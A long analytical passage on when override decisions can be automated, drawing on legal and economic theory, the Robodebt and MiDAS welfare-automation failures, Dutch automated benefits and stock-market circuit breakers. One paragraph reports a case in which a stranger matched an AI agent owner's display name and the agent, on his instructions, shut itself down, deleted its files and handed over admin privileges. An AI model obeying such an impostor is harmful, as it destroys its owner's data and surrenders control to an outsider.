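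A rule can go wrong even when its words are clear, as the legal theorist Lon Fuller pointed out in his 1958 reply to Hart. He imagined local patriots who wanted to mount a working army lorry in the park as a war memorial. The lorry is certainly a vehicle, but keeping it out would do little to serve the purpose of a ban on vehicles. A trading halt at 7% has the same weakness. Nobody can dispute that 7.1 is more than 7, but prices may fall that far after a mistaken order, in a panic, or on news that justifies the lower price.

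Hart considered most cases plain and did not think rules were useless. A fixed trigger always produces an answer, but by his argument, nobody will have chosen the answer it gives in an unforeseen case. How much this matters depends on how often such cases arise and how much harm a wrong answer does.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares rules and standards by the work they require. A good rule requires research before anyone applies it, while a standard takes little work to announce, but somebody has to work out what it means in each case.

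To put this in a simplified form, let F be the extra cost of devising the rule, a the cost of applying it to one case, and b the cost of judging one case under a standard. For n cases, the rule is cheaper when:

F + na < nb, or n > F/(b − a)

If F is 500,000, a is 5 and b is 105, the rule becomes cheaper than the standard after 5,000 cases. A large welfare agency can handle that many cases quickly, so Kaplow's argument favours rules for many of its routine decisions, including those to stop a payment. Emergencies that might justify stopping every payment are rare and seldom alike, which favours a standard. Any one lift also overspeeds very rarely, but manufacturers install the same governor in thousands of lifts, and n includes the cases from all of them. A country may have only one national payments system, and too few emergencies to recover the cost of the research.

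The formula leaves out mistakes and the harm caused by waiting, so a rare intervention may still need a rule if nobody would have time to judge. Rules can also be detailed. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how detailed a law is from whether its content is set before or after people act. A rule can distinguish hundreds of situations, and an official applying a standard can ignore all but one fact. Beggs and Tucker imagine a hospital where a patient might need a score of 0.8 for admission on a quiet day and 0.95 on a busy one. If a trigger ignores something measurable, the remedy may be a more detailed trigger rather than an overseer.

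### Knowledge in many places

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society", a 1945 essay against central economic planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as a machine standing idle or a ship sailing half empty. Statistics leave out these facts because they combine things that differ in location and quality, so an automatic trigger based on totals and averages misses them too. For example, a welfare agency's computer may detect that a claimant's income has doubled, while her caseworker knows that her employer paid two months' wages at once.

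Hayek argued that the person on the spot also needs to know how a decision fits into the wider economy, and so should not decide on local knowledge alone. He thought the price system could provide this information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin economise without having to know why it is scarce.

A train's passenger alarm has to combine a passenger's local knowledge with wider knowledge of the line, without using prices. According to Perez, the alarm on current carriages applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform. The passenger knows there is smoke in the carriage, while the driver knows whether the train is in a tunnel and how far away the next platform is, and controllers know which trains are behind. Stopping in a tunnel might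 trap the passenger with the smoke, so the decision is left to the driver, who knows more about the line.

This arrangement also depends on keeping passengers informed, because frightened people, unlike fluid in a tank, may move while an operator decides what to do. In 2013, an electrical fault at Holland Park station on the London Underground filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. At Clapham Common ten years later, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers let themselves out of a train that was partly inside a tunnel. Perez concludes that the alarm worked as designed in both cases, but nobody told the passengers that staff had received it.

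Misuse is another reason not to let every alarm stop the train. The train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

Hayek's essay supports leaving room for local knowledge, but it doesn't show that a person must make every part of the decision. The alarm follows a fixed rule about the train's position, and that rule determines whether the brakes apply or the driver decides.

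### People adapt to the trigger

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the same can happen to a fraud trigger.

In the earlier bank example, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 transfers above a certain size are fraudulent, and the bank starts to block all transfers above that size automatically. If 80 of the 100 fraudsters learn of the limit and send smaller amounts, the bank will block 920 transfers, of which only 20 are fraudulent. The bank still measures transfers as accurately as before, but the fraudulent share of blocked transfers will have fallen from 10% to about 2%, and the other 80 frauds will not trigger a block.

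The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976 that does not depend on cheating. Forecasters had been predicting the effects of new policies from how people behaved under past ones. Lucas objected that behaviour depends on what people expect policymakers to do, so a new policy changes the relationships the forecasters had measured. For example, high inflation had often gone with low unemployment, but if a government raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, people come to expect it and adjust their wages and prices. The trader who sells before an expected halt is also adjusting to a policy.

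A trigger that people know about may still be useful, because sometimes the aim is to change their behaviour. For example, drivers slow down for speed cameras, which is why the authorities install them.

People adapt to discretion as well. In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used reasoning like Lucas's to argue for rules. In their example, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain. If people expect officials to put up flood defences once the houses are there, they build anyway, but a binding rule against such defences would discourage them. A company can also exaggerate the cost of a safety measure to an official with discretion if only the company knows the true figure. Adaptation is a reason not to rely on old measurements, but it does not show that overseers are harder to exploit than triggers.

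### Central and local control at once

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow classified dangerous systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, failures combine in ways that operators did not plan for and cannot immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance spreads quickly, with little slack to absorb it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a cancelled lecture can usually wait until next week. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

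Tightly coupled systems need central control and prescribed responses, because there is no time for discussion and uncoordinated actions can make matters worse. When a system is complex, the people close to a fault need local control so that they can investigate it and try things that no plan covers. A system with both properties needs both kinds of control at once, and Perrow thought the two were incompatible. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because one can expect them over a long enough period, even if they are rare.

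An automatic trip can respond quickly from the centre, but it cannot investigate locally. It also adds parts that can fail or be attacked. Perez describes malicious software, later named Triton, that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the safety controllers.

Perrow seems to have overstated the conflict between central and local control, at least for crews who train together constantly. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts reported in 1987 that even the lowest-ranking sailors on the deck of a US Navy aircraft carrier could suspend flight operations if they saw danger, despite the ship's strict hierarchy.

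Perrow's theory is a weak argument for human overseers. He thought society should abandon nuclear power, which would make little sense if better supervision could prevent accidents.

### Whose losses count

The earlier comparison of trips and reviewers added up losses as if they all fell on the same owner. In a welfare system, taxpayers lose money to fraud, while claimants bear most of the harm from a false trip. Suppose 30% of fraud alerts are real, a fraudulent payment costs taxpayers 1,000, and a wrongly frozen payment does 300 worth of harm to a family. The average loss is 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 if the office lets a flagged payment through and 0.7 × 300 = 210 if it freezes the payment, so it should freeze it. But if a loss to a poor family counts double, the average loss from freezing rises to 420, and the office should pay. The two calculations differ only in the weight given to the family's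 loss, and no sensor can measure what that weight should be.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, planning scholars at Berkeley, argued in 1973 that solutions to social problems are better or worse, not true or false, and that people judge them by different values. Beggs and Tucker similarly expect people to contest the beliefs underlying a social system, because those beliefs mix social theory, regulation, tradition and prejudice.

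A stop can expose these disagreements. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and faulting the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department then issued a second, similar order. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs. Better measurements of each rig might have answered the court's objection, but they could not have settled how many jobs it was worth losing to reduce the risk of another spill by a given amount.

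Anyone who sets a trigger in such a system is making a political choice, even if it looks like a technical one. This is an argument for giving the choice to someone who has the authority to make it and can be held accountable for it. It isn't an argument for having a person decide every case, since a legislature could debate the weights once and have a machine apply them.

### Overseers have limits too

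Most of these arguments apply to people as well as machines. An official who can only approve or freeze a payment has no more responses than a switch. Psych Safety's guide to *An Introduction to Cybernetics* applies Ashby's law to management and concludes that a narrow, homogeneous group cannot regulate a varied organisation. Hayek argued mainly against central planning by a person or a committee.

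People also do not always understand the signals they receive. In 2014, a toxic gas release killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. High-pressure alarms had sounded in the control room, and the operators had the authority to act, but they wrongly attributed the alarms to a familiar problem with condensate, which they believed was mostly water.

People have an advantage over a fixed trigger because they can add to the list of responses. In Beggs and Tucker's account, a person who believes that the available actions will not work looks for others, whereas a heating controller can only light its fault lamp. A benefits officer might phone the claimant, ask a colleague or release half the money. But this takes time and authority, which a reviewer does not have when given thirty seconds to choose between two buttons.

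### Rule or judgement, machine or person

Any argument that equates automation with fixed rules is weaker if a machine can apply a standard such as "stop if unsafe" to the facts of a case. Language models can already attempt this. Perez had two models from different laboratories read about 1,400 reports of harm involving AI and judge, among other things, whether anything could have stopped the system. Classifying reports afterwards is easier than deciding what to do during an emergency, but it also requires applying a standard to a case.

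The debate about automating interventions often runs together two separate choices: whether to use a rule or judgement, and whether to use a machine or a person. All four combinations are possible:

| | Fixed rule | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine** | A governor stops a lift at a set speed | A language model reads a claimant's file and decides whether to freeze a payment |
| **Person** | A train driver in 1898 has to stop after running over a detonator, a small warning charge on the rail | A train driver today decides where to stop after a passenger alarm between stations |

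Ashby, Hart and Kaplow's arguments concern the choice between rules and judgement. A language model may be able to choose among more responses than an official, and it can consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording, though how well it does so needs testing. In Kaplow's calculation, if machine judgement reduces the cost of deciding a case from 105 to 6 while applying the rule still costs 5, the rule needs 500,000 cases to pay for itself instead of 5,000. Cheap machine judgement therefore makes standards more attractive and removes much of the cost advantage of fixed triggers, but it gives no one a reason to employ more overseers.

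Hayek's argument still partly holds, because a machine can use only the knowledge that reaches it, and some facts are discovered only when someone visits a building or asks the right question. An official at headquarters has the same limitation, so this is an argument against deciding from far away, whether a person or a machine decides. Perrow's argument also applies to both. A machine that can investigate a fault quickly might ease the conflict between central and local control, but it also adds a component whose failures operators may find hard to understand.

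When a machine exercises judgement, people can adapt to it even if there is no published threshold to stay below, by trying one input after another until something works. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner. On his instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Human officials also fall for impostors, but they make somewhat different mistakes from one another. A trick that fools one copy of a model is likely to fool every other copy, much as a shared fault can disable identical sensors together.

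Of the seven arguments, the one that holds up best is that people disagree about whose losses count. Even a machine that predicted every consequence correctly would need a weight for each person's loss, and its accuracy would not give it the authority to choose those weights. But this argument supports human control over the weights more than human approval of every stop. An individual case needs a person mainly when it raises a conflict that nobody with authority has settled. How often that happens varies between systems, so none of the seven arguments proves the strong thesis that nobody can fully automate override decisions in systems with many people.

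## What happened when governments automated decisions about people?

The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that welfare workers, police officers and other front-line officials make public policy as well as carry it out. They deal with citizens in person, have too little time for each case, and must decide how general rules apply to each individual. Their habits and shortcuts become the policy that citizens experience. If caseworkers in one office always ask for payslips before cutting a benefit, claimants there have a protection that is not in any statute.

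*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how much freedom officials in the Dutch student grants department once had. Officials estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They could give a young woman a smaller grant than a man because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

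The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store files and print the officials' decisions. Bovens and Zouridis call the next stage a "screen-level" bureaucracy, where officials still handle cases but fill in fixed forms and follow decision trees. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, software decides nearly all cases, and the people who design it have most of the discretion.

People still exercise discretion when a government automates decisions, because statutes rarely specify everything a program needs. Someone has to choose what figure to use when a claimant's income is missing, how long to wait for a reply, and what to conclude if none comes. A harsh default in the software affects everyone, rather than only the clients of one harsh caseworker.

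Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens returned to the subject in *Automated Discretion* (2020) and found that the engineers' discretion seemed to have grown since 2000. Data analysts, who work out which kinds of case are risky, had also gained wide discretion. Legislators sometimes changed the law to suit the software, and the detailed rules that automation requires left judges less room for judgement on appeal. Front-line officials kept some discretion, because they could still influence a result through the information they entered.

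### Robodebt: dividing a year by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme issued debt notices to people it calculated had received too much in benefits. Each notice was an override, because it replaced an earlier decision to pay. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) describes how a computer took the annual earnings on a person's tax return, spread them evenly over the year and recalculated the person's past benefits. It then issued a notice for any difference from what had been paid, with no human oversight. People who disputed the debt had to contact the department, often after a long wait, and produce documents to show that their original declarations were correct.

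The law, however, set entitlement by what a person earned in each fortnight. An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, a claimant can earn $100 without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job, truthfully reports no income for the other 13 fortnights, and receives the full $500 each time. She owes nothing, but averaging gives:

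averaged earnings = 26,000/26 = 1,000 a fortnight

benefit due on that figure = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 50

debt charged = 13 × (500 − 50) = 5,850

A man who earned $1,000 every fortnight and claimed benefits for 13 fortnights without reporting his wages would receive the same bill, but he would actually owe the money. Both people have the same annual income, so no calculation based on that figure alone can distinguish between them. Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings and least accurate for those with casual or seasonal work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of the year.

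The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Albanese government, which set up the official inquiry after its opponents lost office, says the scheme had more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. After a legal challenge, the state had to repay A$720 million it had collected and pay A$112 million in compensation. The inquiry's report concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", as quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

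### MiDAS: silence as proof of fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* sets out the process:

1. The software flagged a discrepancy between a claimant's record and what an employer had reported.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper.
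3. If no answer came, it recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that the mistake was unintentional.
4. It issued notices demanding the overpaid money and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it began collection, which could include seizing tax refunds and wages.

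Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no way to tell whether a claimant intended to mislead anyone. Some of its flags were also unreliable, because it made the same averaging mistake as Robodebt over a shorter period. An earlier ruling in the same litigation, vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, describes an "income-spreading" formula that averaged a claimant's income over every week of a quarter, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of those weeks.

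Patti Jo Cahoo, after whom the case is named, stopped claiming benefits in 2013 and stopped reading the agency's messages. An examiner opened a fraud case in May 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she didn't answer. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits, plus a fourfold penalty of $28,380. She filed for bankruptcy in 2016.

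The agency later re-examined the findings from October 2013 to August 2015. An early check of 22,427 cases found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to the union newspaper article Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The completed review, which the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports, covered 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed:

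| How the agency first handled the case | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Together that is about 70% of the cases. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. These percentages are shares of fraud findings, so they do not mean that MiDAS mishandled 85% of all benefit claims. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much money but had not meant to commit fraud. The program was much better at finding overpayments than at identifying fraud, which carried the penalty.

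### Who could have stopped them

Robodebt ran for more than four years, and MiDAS made automatic fraud findings for nearly two. Neither system had a trigger to suspend it if too many of its decisions turned out to be wrong, so people had to intervene to stop them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined four checks that "did not or could not" end the Australian scheme: government lawyers, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner's office. Lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle to ending it. Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, interprets the report as saying that the scheme's conflict with social security law was known from the start. The Albanese government says ministers dismissed repeated warnings from victims, public servants and lawyers. It is not a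 neutral source on its predecessor, but it did take a Federal Court ruling in late 2019 to end the scheme.

Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations concern warnings that are not passed on or acted on. It wanted departments either to finalise draft legal advice within three months or to record why they had not. It also wanted significant first-instance tribunal decisions on social security to be published, and a system for bringing them to senior officials' attention. Without such a system, a claimant can win an appeal while the department keeps using the formula and repeats the mistake in the next case.

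The director of Michigan's agency had clear authority to change MiDAS. According to a later opinion in the litigation, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (FindLaw), Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in April 2014, received updates at least every two weeks and had the final say over forms and procedures. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had unsuccessfully advised against the fraud decision trees, but it is unclear whether he told her, her predecessor or both. Moffet-Massey said she had not known of any problems. She ordered the automatic findings to stop in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Government Technology reports that records suggest officials should have known about a data problem more than a year earlier.

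Other employees saw the effects but could not intervene. The head of the unit that collected overpayments testified that she had no power to stop collection. When claimants called to question a fraud finding, agency policy required her staff to tell them to hang up and call customer service.

Appeals gave little warning of wrongful fraud findings because so many people missed the deadline. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had failed to give accused claimants proper notice in 2014, which kept them from appealing in time. Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that were appealed. Appeals were also decided slowly, and the backlog reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

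### Where automatic decisions work

The Dutch government also lets computers make millions of decisions, and the two cases that Zouridis and colleagues describe caused much less trouble. When a child is born, the municipality registers the birth and passes the details to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares an application for child benefit and asks the parents to check it. In 2014 a computer decided 77% of these applications. Civil servants handled the rest, which either looked like a fraud risk or had an international element and incomplete records. The payment changes automatically when the child reaches a set age.

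Income tax works in a similar way. The tax authority fills in the return with information from employers and benefit agencies, and the taxpayer corrects and signs it. A computer decides about 90% of 11 million returns a year, and officials decide the remaining 1.1 million or so.

Parents do not have to queue or persuade anyone, and families in the same circumstances receive the same amount. A rule based on a child's age also leaves no room for an official's personal views, such as whether women can sew. By Kaplow's reasoning, a rule that applies to this many families is well worth the work of writing it.

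Child benefit is also easier to decide than fraud because it depends mainly on a child's age and registration, which a database can record accurately, whereas no database records what a claimant intended. The Dutch systems ask people to check the facts before the decision and send difficult cases to an official. MiDAS, by contrast, treated an unanswered question as an answer. The figures from Zouridis and colleagues measure how many cases computers decide, but not how many they decide correctly. Other agencies use the tax authority's income figure to set means-tested benefits, so one error in it can affect several payments.

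### Job centres and inspectors

Some tasks in employment services are as simple as administering child benefit, while others are as hard as judging fraud. Australia planned to move most jobseekers to an online service with no personal adviser, starting in mid-2022. Considine and colleagues weighed arguments and existing research about the plan, but did not measure the new service's results.

They accept that much of the work suits a computer. A program can suggest vacancies at little cost, and a poor suggestion does little harm because the jobseeker can ignore it. Online services save people trips to appointments and spare them some of the stigma of attending a job centre. They could also reduce "creaming", in which advisers paid by results concentrate on clients who would find work easily.

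Assessing what help someone needs is harder to automate, because people often do not mention violence at home, addiction or a criminal record in a first questionnaire. These problems tend to emerge in later conversations, and an adviser can then move the person to a higher level of support. Without those conversations, a wrong classification may last. Automated profiling can also treat some groups unfairly. Considine and colleagues cite a study of a Flemish system that used a stand-in for ethnicity. Among jobseekers who later found work, the system had wrongly rated those born outside Belgium as at high risk of long-term unemployment more than twice as often as those born in Belgium.

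The case for human judgement is strongest when the service penalises someone. Under the Australian plan, jobseekers who fail to show that they have met their obligations automatically receive demerit points, which lead to sanctions at set thresholds. The law excuses people in a personal crisis, but officials have to decide what counts as one. Considine and colleagues give the example of a pet's death, which might not count if the owner had only just got the pet, but might if a dog had been someone's only companion for ten years. They acknowledge that advisers can also be indifferent or punitive.

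Officials' use of discretion can be more disciplined than the Dutch grants office case suggests. *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation* (Petersen, Christensen and Hildebrandt, 2020) found that social workers in Danish child protection reached decisions through consultation and shared skill. In 2018, the Danish government had agreed to write new laws with "objective criteria" wherever possible, so that computers could handle more cases. Such criteria move some discretion from officials to legislators, who are more accountable to voters but know nothing about the particular child.

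Most automation leaves an official in the process. In *Automation and discretion*, de Boer and Raaphorst (2021) tested how it changes that official's behaviour. They surveyed inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority in autumn 2018. Of the 549 who gave complete responses, 82 used INSPECT, a program that turned their observations into a verdict on whether a business had complied. Inspectors using INSPECT needed a supervisor's permission to depart from its verdict.

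De Boer and Raaphorst expected INSPECT's users to apply rules more strictly and to pay less attention to circumstances and other people's opinions. The results only partly agreed:

| Measure | Standardised effect of using INSPECT | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, legal style | +0.097 | 0.044 |
| Explaining rules and weighing circumstances | +0.063 | 0.279 |
| Considering the views of others, such as colleagues | +0.109 | 0.064 |
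| Discretion that inspectors felt they had | −0.086 | 0.069 |

All the effects are small, and only the increase in legal style is statistically significant at the 5% level. Inspectors who used the program felt they had slightly less discretion, but this did not explain the difference in style. The survey compared users with non-users at one point in time, so the groups may have differed before INSPECT was introduced. It also measured perceived discretion with a single question. The study is still useful evidence against the assumption that officials lose their discretion as soon as software is introduced. The minister stopped the program's development in April 2019 because of its cost and poor management.

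### Bad automation or bad policy?

The central fault in Robodebt was legal. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary from Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme did not comply with the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income. The scheme divided annual earnings by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, which would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had done it on paper. A program supplied with accurate fortnightly earnings could have calculated most of the debts correctly. Automation made it practical to apply the unlawful method to hundreds of thousands of people, and removed the officials who might have asked for payslips before sending a bill.

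In Michigan, 85% of the fraud findings made by the computer were reversed, compared with 44% of those that investigators saw. If the two groups of cases were otherwise alike, human review greatly reduced the share of wrong findings, but nearly half of the findings made with review were still wrong. The comparison is only suggestive, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. One reason review could fail is that staff who made fraud findings used the same decision trees as the software. Those trees treated a failure to respond as fraud.

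Policy choices made these errors more likely and more expensive. The consulting firm CSG had advised Michigan to have the computer recommend a decision and an examiner review it, but the agency did not do this. CSG also proposed that examiners should need a manager's approval to disagree with the computer, and it wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh. If the agency had followed all of this advice, a person would have checked each case, but under pressure to agree with the computer. The law set the high penalties, which would have hurt wrongly accused claimants whether a person or a computer made the decision.

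Neither government faced the urgency that justifies an automatic brake. The payments were often months or years old, and a week spent checking a file would have done the state almost no harm. In the earlier comparison of a trip with a reviewer, D (the harm done while waiting) was therefore close to zero. The share of real hazards, p, was only about 0.15 among Michigan's computer-decided cases, if the later review was right. With values this low, a reviewer with authority to look beyond the decision tree is the better choice. This supports the weak thesis for accusations of fraud, but the Dutch child benefit system shows why the thesis does not extend to every decision about people.

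### Rules on automated decisions up to 2026

Michigan kept MiDAS but changed who could accuse people of fraud. From August 2015 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency required trained staff to review every potential fraud case, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). The state later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The US Department of Labor had already told the agency in September 2015 that an automated system may not make such findings, although Moffet-Massey disputed its reading of the regulations. Complaints continued after human review began, and in 2021 a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that he still heard every day from people with similar problems.

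European law restricts automated decisions more broadly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. A country can authorise exceptions by law if it provides safeguards. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions than before, but people can still contest them and ask for a human to intervene. The Act treats a decision as solely automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in it, so a decision should still count as solely automated if a clerk merely confirms the computer's result.

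Australia has moved more slowly towards a general law. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. People would have a clear route to review and plain explanations, and business rules would be published so that outside experts could check them. The Commission also proposed a body to audit the systems for fairness and technical soundness. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 imposes a narrower duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use in decisions that significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions these are. An agency could meet that duty by disclosing that a computer compares tax records with benefit payments, without mentioning that it divides a year's earnings by 26.

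## Do automatic trading halts work?

Unlike Michigan's benefit claimants, who did not know how MiDAS would treat their answers, traders on a stock exchange know exactly how far prices must fall before trading stops, and they can sell before that happens. A trading halt is therefore a harder test for a fixed trigger than a frozen payment. Exchanges also have far less time to act than a welfare office. Prices can fall by 10% in 15 minutes, so D, the harm done while a reviewer thinks, may be large.

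American exchanges introduced market-wide automatic halts, known as circuit breakers, in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 22.6% on 19 October 1987. A presidential task force found that parts of the market had in effect closed that day through chaos and system failure, and argued that it would be better to plan closures in advance. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges' official review of the March 2020 halts, recounts this history.

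### Two kinds of trigger

The US market-wide halt depends on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. It works as follows:

1. Before the market opens, a computer takes the index's previous closing value and calculates the levels 7%, 13% and 20% below it.
2. From 9:30 a.m., it compares the index with those levels every second.
3. If the index has fallen 7%, the computer alerts the exchanges, and they stop trading in every share for 15 minutes.
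4. Each share then reopens through an auction, which collects orders to buy and sell and matches them at a single price.
5. A fall of 13% leads to another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The 7% and 13% halts can each occur only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close.

Single securities have price bands as well. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, announced them as "Limit Up-Limit Down" in *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. If a large company's shares have traded at an average of $100 over the past five minutes, a 5% band prevents trades below $95 or above $105. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the shares pauses trading for five minutes and then holds an auction.

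The band depends on how fast a share's price moves, while the market-wide halt depends on how far the index has fallen since the previous day's close. A share that loses 1% every five minutes can stay inside its band all morning, because the band moves down with it. If most large shares do the same, the index will eventually be down 7%, which triggers the market-wide halt.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

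Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9%, and it recovered within minutes. The fall did not trigger the market-wide trading halt, whose lowest threshold was then 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules did not allow a halt at that level after 2:30 p.m.

A much smaller halt did trigger at the Chicago exchange company CME, for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. One fund manager's algorithm had sold about 35,000 of these contracts in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28, after the contract's price fell rapidly by 5%, CME's system paused trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to the official report quoted in Drum (2010).

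CME Group (2010) said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and credited it with the rally that followed. CME was assessing its own system, but the timing supports its account. Prices began to recover while the algorithm was still selling, which it did until 2:51, because other traders, many using their own programs, had come back to buy.

A needless five-second pause does almost no harm, so C in the earlier comparison is tiny. But this pause covered only one contract. About 14% of individual securities fell more than 10% below their 2:40 price, and some traded for a penny. The pause had left people to decide whether to cancel clearly mistaken trades, so CME called for uniform cancellation standards, set in advance.

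After the crash, the SEC approved the price bands and a market-wide halt that triggers more easily. The lowest threshold, previously a 10% fall in the Dow, became a 7% fall in the broader S&P 500.

### 24 August 2015: the index that had not opened

On the morning of 24 August 2015, the most heavily traded fund that follows the S&P 500 opened 5.2% below its previous close, and by 9:35 it was down 7.8%. The published index never fell more than 5.2% below its previous close, so it did not trigger the market-wide halt. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), whose main findings are reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, explains the difference. The index took each share's price from the exchange that listed it, and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), where people take part in the opening on volatile days, had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies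 by 9:35. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices.

For example, if every share has lost 8% of its value but shares making up a third of the index have not yet opened, the index shows a fall of only about 5.3% (8% × 2/3).

The market-wide halt did not trigger that day, but the price bands repeatedly paused trading in single securities. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 such pauses, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Four in five exchange-traded products had no pause, while one fund had 11, according to an analysis for the SEC (2017).

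A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. When many of those shares have not started trading, these traders do not know what the fund is worth, so they have good reason to hold off. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses occurred because trading surged while the traders who usually stand ready to buy and sell withdrew. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that exchanges made matters worse by responding at different times and in different ways.

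Human judgement contributed to the trouble here. The NYSE took extra time to find fair opening prices, which is sensible for one share, but it did so for hundreds. As a result, the market-wide trigger relied on old prices, and fund traders had no prices to work from. This is close to what Perrow meant by a complex, tightly coupled system, in which two safeguards that each work on their own can interfere with each other.

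### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. If the CSI 300 index of large companies rose or fell by 5%, trading would stop for 15 minutes, and at 7% it would stop for the day. The breaker tripped at both levels on its first day. After the 15-minute halt, the index took seven minutes of trading to reach the 7% limit, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). The World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016) reports that the trading day on 7 January lasted 14 minutes, or 29 including the pause.

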